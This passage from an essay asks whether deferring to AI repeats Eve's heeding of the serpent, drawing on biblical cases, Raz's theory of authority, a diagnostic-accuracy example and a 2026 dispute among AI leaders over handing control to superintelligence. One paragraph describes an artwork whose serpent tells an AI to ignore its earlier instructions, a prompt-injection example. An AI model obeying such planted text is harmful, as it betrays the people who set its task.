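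Another response is to deny that machines reason, because they do not understand what they produce. That may be right, but it is a claim about minds and would need evidence from outside Genesis. Some writers instead stop arguing over intelligence. A contributor to Imagining the Digital Future, a research centre at an American university, argues that AI seems to threaten the usefulness of humans only if people mistake cognition for their most important capacity.

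The Bible isn't uniform on this either. In USCCB's *Wisdom*, the writer mocks Egyptians for worshipping the most loathsome animals, which "as regards stupidity" are worse than the rest (15:18). The editors' note suggests he may mean crocodiles, serpents and scarabs. He plainly thinks it is more shameful to worship a stupid animal than a clever one, so he would presumably find deferring to a brilliant machine less ridiculous than worshipping a scarab. But in the verse just before, he ranks people above their idols because people are alive, and a brilliant machine is not.

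### Doubts about human rank

All these replies assume that God placed humans above other things. Someone who does not believe this has no reason to accept the first step of the argument about AI. The Humanist's *Ahead of the Curve* makes fun of the evangelical signatories for consulting a book written "thousands of years before AI was even dreamed of", and includes their sentence about dominion among the more bizarre excerpts. The Bible's age doesn't refute the argument, since old books can contain principles that apply to new cases. The magazine also complains that most of the verses the signatories list have little to do with the points beside them. This is fairer, since none of the verses beside the sentence on dominion mentions anything humans have made.

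In *We created AI and found ourselves back in Eden*, an essay for the secularist magazine *The Freethinker*, the artist Jānis Kauss (2026) writes that the story of Adam and Eve always struck him as a little illogical, because an all-knowing and all-powerful God would know what people will do and could stop them, and so would have no need to test them. Kauss began to see the point of a test only when people built AI systems and could not be sure how the systems would behave.

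He turned the idea into an online artwork. Once a month an AI enters a simulated garden, where its task is to collect every fruit except the apple. If it meets the serpent, it receives a message telling it to ignore all earlier instructions about the apple. Security researchers call this *prompt injection*, planting text where an AI system will read it in the hope that the system will follow it instead of its real instructions.

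Like Spencer, Kauss makes AI the new Adam, so his serpent tempts the machine rather than its users. He doesn't argue against human rank over other creatures, but his version of the story doesn't depend on it. The AI should ignore the serpent's message because it doesn't come from whoever set the task, whether the sender is a beast, an angel or another programmer. An unbeliever could likewise say that Eve's mistake was to let an unauthorized voice cancel an instruction, without referring to the snake's rank.

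Ecological critics object to the idea that humans rank above other creatures at all. Lynn White, who blamed Western Christianity for the environmental crisis, described it as teaching that "no item in creation has any purpose save to serve man's purposes". Walker-Jones reports that the philosopher Jacques Derrida went further and linked Adam's naming of the animals to the violence of Cain and Abel. Others reply that dominion, read in the context of the whole Bible, cannot justify exploitation, but the gentler rule they defend still leaves humans in charge.

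These critics weaken the Genesis half of the analogy more than the AI half. They object to human rule over animals because animals are living things that people have harmed. If the snake was Eve's kin, as Walker-Jones's reading of the naming scene implies, she did not reverse any hierarchy by listening to it. But someone who thinks of animals as family can still regard a chatbot as a tool.

That changes if AI systems can suffer. An essay published by Ljudmila, a digital arts group in Slovenia, describes hypothetical AIs that are much more intelligent than humans and feel wider extremes of pleasure and pain. The essayist suggests that their moral claim might be at least as strong as that of humans. If so, people would owe them care, but not necessarily obedience, just as parents owe a newborn care without having to obey it.

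## Whether taking advice from an inferior is wrong

Even if an AI system ranks below the people who use it, they do wrong by following it only if heeding an inferior is itself wrong. Genesis 3 can't settle that, because heeding the serpent also meant breaking God's command. The assumption is easier to test when stated as a rule, which has three versions of differing strength.

- The strong rule: never follow a subordinate's word.
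- The middle rule: never follow a subordinate's word against a known command of God.
- The weak rule: never let a subordinate settle a question that your own office requires you to judge.

An office here means any role that carries duties, such as a judge's, a doctor's or a parent's.

### Animals that knew better

In Numbers 22, a man does wrong by ignoring an animal. The king of Moab hires a foreign prophet, Balaam, to curse the Israelites. On the road Balaam's donkey sees an angel with a drawn sword, but Balaam does not. She turns off into a field, then crushes his foot against a wall, and finally lies down under him, and each time he beats her. God then lets her speak, and she asks what she has done to deserve it. Balaam replies that he would kill her if he had a sword. She asks whether she, the donkey he has always ridden, has ever behaved like this before, and he admits that she has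 not. Only then does God let him see the angel, who tells him that the donkey saved his life by turning aside.

Nobody in the story doubts that Balaam outranks his donkey. She argues from her record, since a reliable animal that suddenly refuses to go on has probably noticed something. That is a good reason to pay attention to her, whatever her rank.

A defender of the strong rule could answer that God opened the donkey's mouth, so Balaam was hearing from God. But the donkey swerved before she could speak, and the angel says that her swerving saved Balaam's life. Accepting this answer also means giving up the rule, because if God may speak through a donkey, nobody can dismiss a message just because the messenger is an inferior. The listener has to consider the message itself, as Ansell thinks Eve should have done.

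The serpent and Balaam's donkey are the only animals that talk in the Hebrew Bible. Both rank below humans, but the stories treat them in opposite ways because the serpent urged a woman to break God's command and the donkey kept a man away from God's angel. However, Balaam offers to turn back only after he has seen the angel himself, so the story supports heeding an animal's warning more clearly than it supports obeying an animal.

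Two other passages often cited here are weaker evidence. Proverbs 6:6 tells the lazy person to go to the ant and "consider her ways", but the ant gives no advice. The person learns by watching it store food without a ruler to give it orders. In Job 12:7-8, Job sarcastically tells his friends to ask the beasts, the birds and the fish, who will teach them. The friends have been lecturing him on God's power, and he means that any animal knows as much. Still, neither writer seems to find anything shameful in learning from a lower creature.

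Advice from an inferior usually comes from a human subordinate. In 2 Kings 5 Naaman, a Syrian general with a skin disease, learns from a captive Israelite girl that a prophet in her country could cure him. The prophet tells him to wash in the Jordan, and Naaman storms off, insulted that the remedy is so trivial. His servants persuade him to try it, and he recovers. He benefits both times he listens to a subordinate. Naaman outranks the girl only by social custom, whereas Balaam outranks his donkey by creation. Together, the two stories refute most of the strong rule because they cover both kinds of rank.

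### Against a known command

Chrysostom relied on the middle rule, not the strong one. He blamed Eve for giving a servant's advice more weight than the Creator's command. The middle rule fits the Eden story because Eve knew the command when she broke it.

The middle rule would forbid the same things without the word "subordinate". In 1 Kings 13 God sends a prophet from Judah to Bethel with orders to eat and drink nothing there. An old prophet of Bethel invites him to dinner, tells him "I also am a prophet as you are", and falsely claims that an angel has authorised the meal. The guest eats, and a lion kills him on the way home. Like Eve, he eats what God has forbidden because someone persuades him that it is all right. But his adviser is his equal and claims to be passing on an angel's message. Paul goes further and tells the Galatians to reject a different gospel even if an angel brings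 it (1:8).

The adviser's low rank could still make the offence worse, as Calvin thought. On that view, though, the offence is disobeying God, and the low rank only makes it more embarrassing.

The middle rule also covers few uses of AI. No command of God concerns which route a driver takes to work or how a company lays out a spreadsheet. The rule does apply when a chatbot suggests that a witness slant his testimony, or drafts the messages for an affair, but a believer can see that these are wrong without a theory about the rank of machines.

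The rule concerns commands that a person knows, so it does not apply when a persuasive adviser changes what she thinks the command is, even though it seems as if it should. Hess showed that God's order in Genesis 2 shrinks a little each time someone restates it in Genesis 3. Similarly, someone could ask a chatbot whether the ban on false witness covers a misleading reference for a friend and be persuaded that it does not. If she then writes the reference, she breaks the command without believing that she is doing so.

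### What one's office requires

The weak rule allows much delegation. In Exodus 18 Moses sits from morning until evening judging the Israelites' disputes. His father-in-law Jethro, a Midianite priest, tells him that he will wear himself out and should appoint others to decide the small cases while he keeps the hard ones. Moses does so and remains Israel's judge. Deuteronomy 17:8-13 even requires local courts to take cases that are too hard for them to the priests and the judge in office, and to do what they decide. On these texts, a judge would fail in his office if he let someone who had not been appointed to decide cases decide them for him.

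The weak rule therefore needs an account of who holds which office, and that account comes from the commission, not from Genesis 3. If the commission appoints humans to govern the earth, people who leave the governing to a machine neglect their office, even when the machine's advice is sound and breaks no command. The weak rule would then cover far more uses of AI than the middle rule does, such as a court letting software set prison sentences or a city letting software divide up its budget.

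An argument from God's commission to rule could easily cover too much. God gives the commission to humans together, and Genesis does not list decisions that each person must make alone. A farmer who lets a thermostat heat her greenhouse is still keeping her garden. To argue from the commission that a particular doctor or judge must decide something personally, a believer has to add premises from law, professional ethics or church teaching, and believers disagree about those.

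An adviser's rank matters less here than one might expect. A judge who asked the king to write his verdicts would neglect his office as badly as one who asked his clerk or a machine, because nobody appointed any of them to decide the case. This is close to DeBenedictis's view that authority depends on God's appointment, not natural standing.

### The argument from accuracy

The obvious objection to the weak rule is that a machine may be better at the job. If the machine would answer a question more accurately than the person whose office it is to answer, she seems to serve the office badly by insisting on her own answer.

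The legal philosopher Joseph Raz (2006), in *The Problem of Authority*, asked how anyone could be justified in "subjecting one's will to that of another". His answer, the service conception, makes authority depend on what it does for the people under it. A person should accept an authority's directives if trying to follow them would make her act more in line with the reasons that already apply to her than relying on her own judgment would, and if getting the matter right is more important than deciding it for herself. Such a directive replaces her own judgment. The authority is supposed to have weighed her reasons already, so if she added the directive to them, she would count some of them twice.

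Raz was writing about authorities that impose duties, which a diagnostic program does not do. But his conditions also apply fairly easily to advice, and they don't include rank. On his view, a general should follow a slave girl's advice on curing skin diseases if she knows more about the subject than he does.

Suppose a doctor and an AI system each give a yes-or-no diagnosis for the same 100 patients. The doctor gets 80 right and the system gets 90 right. Judged by accuracy alone, always deferring to the system is better than working alone, because 10 more patients get the right diagnosis.

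Overriding the system when she thinks it is wrong will improve her accuracy further only if more than half of her overrides are right. There are only two possible answers, so either she or the system must be right whenever they disagree. Each right override therefore adds one correct diagnosis, and each wrong one takes one away.

It is hard for the doctor to know when to overrule the system. Suppose her mistakes are unrelated to the system's. Then, out of 100 patients, both are wrong about 2, only the system is wrong about 8, and only the doctor is wrong about 18. They disagree about 26 patients, and she is right about only 8 of those. Always following the system gives 90 right answers, and always keeping her own gives 80. Overruling it 10 times raises the total to 92 if she is right 6 times, and lowers it to 88 if she is right 4 times. The total would reach 98 if she overruled it in exactly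 the 8 cases where only the system was wrong.

So besides being a good doctor, she has to be good at noticing when the system is wrong. People often aren't good at this. In the experiment with an adviser that was right 75% of the time, only about a third of the overrides were right.

The "more than half" threshold also depends on all mistakes being equally bad, and in medicine they rarely are. Suppose that missing a cancer does five times as much harm as a false alarm. When the system reports no cancer and the doctor suspects one, overriding it is worthwhile if she is right more than one time in six. An accuracy score doesn't measure how much worse a missed cancer is, so someone has to judge that, and the patient surely has a say.

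Philosophers also disagree about whether people should always defer to even a very reliable system. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, accepts that some systems are reliable enough to count as authorities on a subject, but rejects the view that their outputs should replace a user's own reasons. The usual worries about deferring to experts, such as following them uncritically, are greater with AI because its workings are opaque and it doesn't signal when it is failing. Lange proposes that users treat an AI's answer as part of their total evidence. For example, a doctor who knows that a patient has just taken a drug that distorts a blood test would have grounds to override a system that lacks this information.

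Lange argues that weighing the answer in this way preserves people's expertise and gives them a basis for real oversight, though it is demanding in practice. Expertise affects the arithmetic, since a doctor who always defers may lose the skill she needs to spot the system's mistakes. But the threshold still applies to a doctor who weighs everything. If she gives her own hunches too much weight, her patients would be better off if she simply deferred.

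### Whether responsibility can be handed over

Religious critics can accept all of this and still reply that a person cannot hand over responsibility. Leo XIV (2026) made this argument in *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*, an address on 30 October to a meeting organised by the Vatican's academy for bioethics. He called machines tools, not persons, and objected that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood, as some people propose, could obscure human responsibility and leave anyone a system harms facing "a faceless entity". He also said that decisions about human life, freedom and the use of force must remain subject to "effective, informed and responsible human oversight", according to the English text in Marcus (2026), *Report from the Vatican*, by a cognitive scientist who was in the audience.

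His examples were target lists and border control databases, which can reduce a person to a data point. He urged governments to move towards a ban on lethal autonomous weapons and cited Pope Francis's view that a machine should never choose to take a human life.

The address contains two different standards. Leo XIV first said that certain decisions "must never be delegated", which suggests that a person has to make them. The other standard, human oversight, can be met even if a machine makes the decision, provided that someone can examine and reverse it. An officer who approves a hundred targets an hour from a list drawn up by software oversees the decisions in a formal sense but hardly makes them. The words "effective" and "informed" would probably rule this out, and without them the looser standard would require very little.

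Genesis 3 gives more support to the idea that people remain responsible when they act on advice than to any rule about the adviser's rank. God judges the man and the woman even though each blames someone else's advice.

But it doesn't follow that they should never have taken advice. A doctor who relies on a system that is right 90 times in 100 still has to answer for relying on it and for the 10 patients it gets wrong. If she decided alone and got 20 wrong, she would have to answer for those too. Her responsibility requires her to know how reliable the system is with patients like hers and to be able to say why she trusted it.

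The philosopher Robert Wolff offered a secular version of the reply. He claimed that authority is incompatible with moral autonomy, and Joseph Raz's account of authority is one answer to him (Gur 2024, *The Razian Response to Philosophical Anarchism*). Believers cannot simply borrow Wolff's argument, because if submitting to another's will were always wrong, it would be wrong to submit to God's, and Adam and Eve would have been right to decide for themselves.

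### The dispute among AI leaders

In November 2026, AI company leaders argued publicly about much the same question. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios on a view common inside Anthropic that humanity should give some decision-making power to superintelligent systems. Supporters apply the argument from accuracy on a larger scale. They reason that once AI can cure diseases or prevent disasters better than any person, refusing to hand over control looks irrational or even unethical. They compare this to self-driving cars, arguing that people should drive much less if statistics show the cars are safer.

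Rivals objected, including Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta and wrote that nobody should be okay with a "handover" of society, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, had been making a slightly different point for weeks. *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), an essay adapted from a lecture at Harvard, discusses where more capable AI might take society. The Harvard Crimson (2026) reports that he told the lecture audience that people in the industry agree on this future only "because people share the intuition that it is inevitable". If Ball is right, many of them agree on it because they no longer expect to have a choice, not because they have concluded that AI ought to decide.

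Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "absurd" to suggest that he wants people to surrender their free will. He distinguished letting AI govern people from letting it complete a task. As quoted in Mills (2026), *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, he wrote that neither efficiency nor security could justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination". For tasks such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, he thinks more AI agency is clearly desirable in many cases and will save lives. He also thinks companies may need to limit how far AI builds its successors without supervision.

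Amodei and Altman disagree less than their quarrel suggests. *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Amodei calling AI governance "a terrible idea", and *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that Altman used the same phrase about a gradual handover. Amodei accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control while building the same kind of products. His complaint about the slogans is fair, but his own distinction between completing tasks and making decisions will be hard to apply, because a system that completes the task of allocating hospital beds also decides who gets treated.

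Amodei's distinction corresponds to Raz's second condition. Most people care more about a safe journey than about steering the car themselves, but they may well care more about governing themselves than about having the most efficient government. Amodei compared the choice to the old argument over autocracy. *Legitimacy Democracy and Razian Authority* goes further, arguing that the first condition, which tests whether people would act better by following an authority, does not capture what makes a democracy legitimate. A dictator who made better laws than parliament would pass that test and still have no right to rule.

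Wes Moore, the governor of Maryland, brought the Bible into the dispute. Mills reported that he cited Genesis and said God had entrusted the earth to people, "not to robots, not to agents". Moore was appealing to the commission. He didn't mention the serpent, and didn't need to, because the question was who had the job, not whether people had been tempted out of it. Genesis doesn't specify how much of the job people may do through machines.

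Elon Musk's forecast comes closer to the inversion reading. He expects superintelligence to leave the human race "like pet Labradors", which would put people in the place of the animals they once ruled. But the inversion reading is about a choice, and a Labrador doesn't choose its owner. By the end of the month, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman were arguing in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, meant to prevent such a reversal. They seem to think rank alone would not keep people in charge of something far more capable than they are.

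### The doctor

The strong rule would forbid the doctor in the example to use the diagnostic system, and would also stop her listening to a nurse. The middle rule lets her follow the system's advice unless it recommends something her religion forbids, and no command of God tells her whether a shadow on a scan is a tumour. Leo gave an example of a forbidden decision in June 2026, when he told a Catholic medical foundation that no doctor should decide on the life of an embryo or an elderly person "on the basis of laboratory algorithms", as the National Catholic Register reported. He was talking about ending lives, which in his view would be wrong even if the doctor made the decision without a computer.

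How the weak rule applies depends on what her office is. If it is to produce diagnoses with her own mind, she must not let the system settle them. But if it is to get patients well, and deferring gives 10 more of them the right diagnosis, her office may require her to defer. The Vatican's language fits the second description better. In a message about AI and medicine, the Holy See (2025) called health professionals "guardians and servants of human life" and praised research into what AI could do for them. Someone who rejected a better instrument out of pride in her own judgment would be a poor guardian of her patients' lives.

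After the system's yes or no, the doctor still has to decide how much worse a missed cancer is than a false alarm, whether an 85-year-old would want the operation, and how to tell him. A system could advise on those questions too, perhaps well, but the patient is entitled to have a person take responsibility for the answer.

### The ranked feed

A feed gives a user no advice to follow or refuse, so the strong and middle rules, which concern a subordinate's word, don't clearly apply to it. This is a gap in the rules, because the experiment on X found that the order of posts can make people colder towards the other party. Someone whose feed gradually led him to despise his neighbours would be breaking the command to love them without obeying anyone. Chrysostom's observation that the serpent gave Eve a new desire describes his situation better than any rule about whose word to follow.

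The weak rule does better if a person's office includes looking after his own attention. Proverbs 4:23 supports that by telling the reader to keep his heart above everything else he guards, and the Hebrew has a noun formed from *shamar*, the verb for what Adam was to do with the garden. Nobody can judge every post before deciding whether to see it, and readers have always relied on editors to choose for them. But a reader can decide how much of the choosing to leave to the software, for example by switching to chronological order or closing the app.

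The people who write the ranking rules influence far more than their own hearts. *Lecture I* (2024), on governing what the lecturer calls the Algorithmic City, argues that software that stands between people and what they see already governs a large part of their lives. It says that working out how the software could do so with proper authority should be a priority. Under the weak rule, the company is exercising an office that nobody gave it, though the user may also be neglecting one.

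### The believer and the chatbot

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether she should move her mother, who has dementia, into a care home. Under the strong rule she should not ask, which is absurd, because the rule would also forbid her to ask her own adult daughter. The middle rule gives her little help. She knows the command to honour her parents, which rules out abandoning her mother but does not settle whether to choose a care home with trained nurses or to look after her mother at home, exhausted.

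The weak rule has the most to offer, because the question is hers to answer. Writing about disputes over food and holy days, Paul says each person should be "fully convinced" in their own mind and will give an account to God (Romans 14:5, 12). He makes no exception for people whose advisers are wiser than they are.

The argument from accuracy is also much weaker here than in the clinic. The figures of 80 and 90 made sense because someone could eventually find out who had cancer. No one can check a chatbot's answers about ageing mothers in that way, so she can't tell whether it meets Raz's first condition. The chatbot may also fail the second, because it matters to her mother, and perhaps to God, that the daughter makes the decision herself.

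The chatbot can still be useful. It can explain what dementia care involves, ask what her mother used to say she wanted, or point out that she hasn't mentioned her brother. She can check and weigh what it says herself. The fault would begin if she stopped weighing its advice and followed it just because the chatbot gave it.

Some believers do hand such questions over, as their traditions tell them to. An Orthodox Jew may take a question of religious law to a rabbi and follow his ruling, much as Deuteronomy 17 required. The rabbi has the training and standing to rule, and he can ask her about things she hadn't thought to tell him. A chatbot that found his published rulings for her would be doing a librarian's work. If it ruled on her mother's case itself, only she could take responsibility for the ruling.
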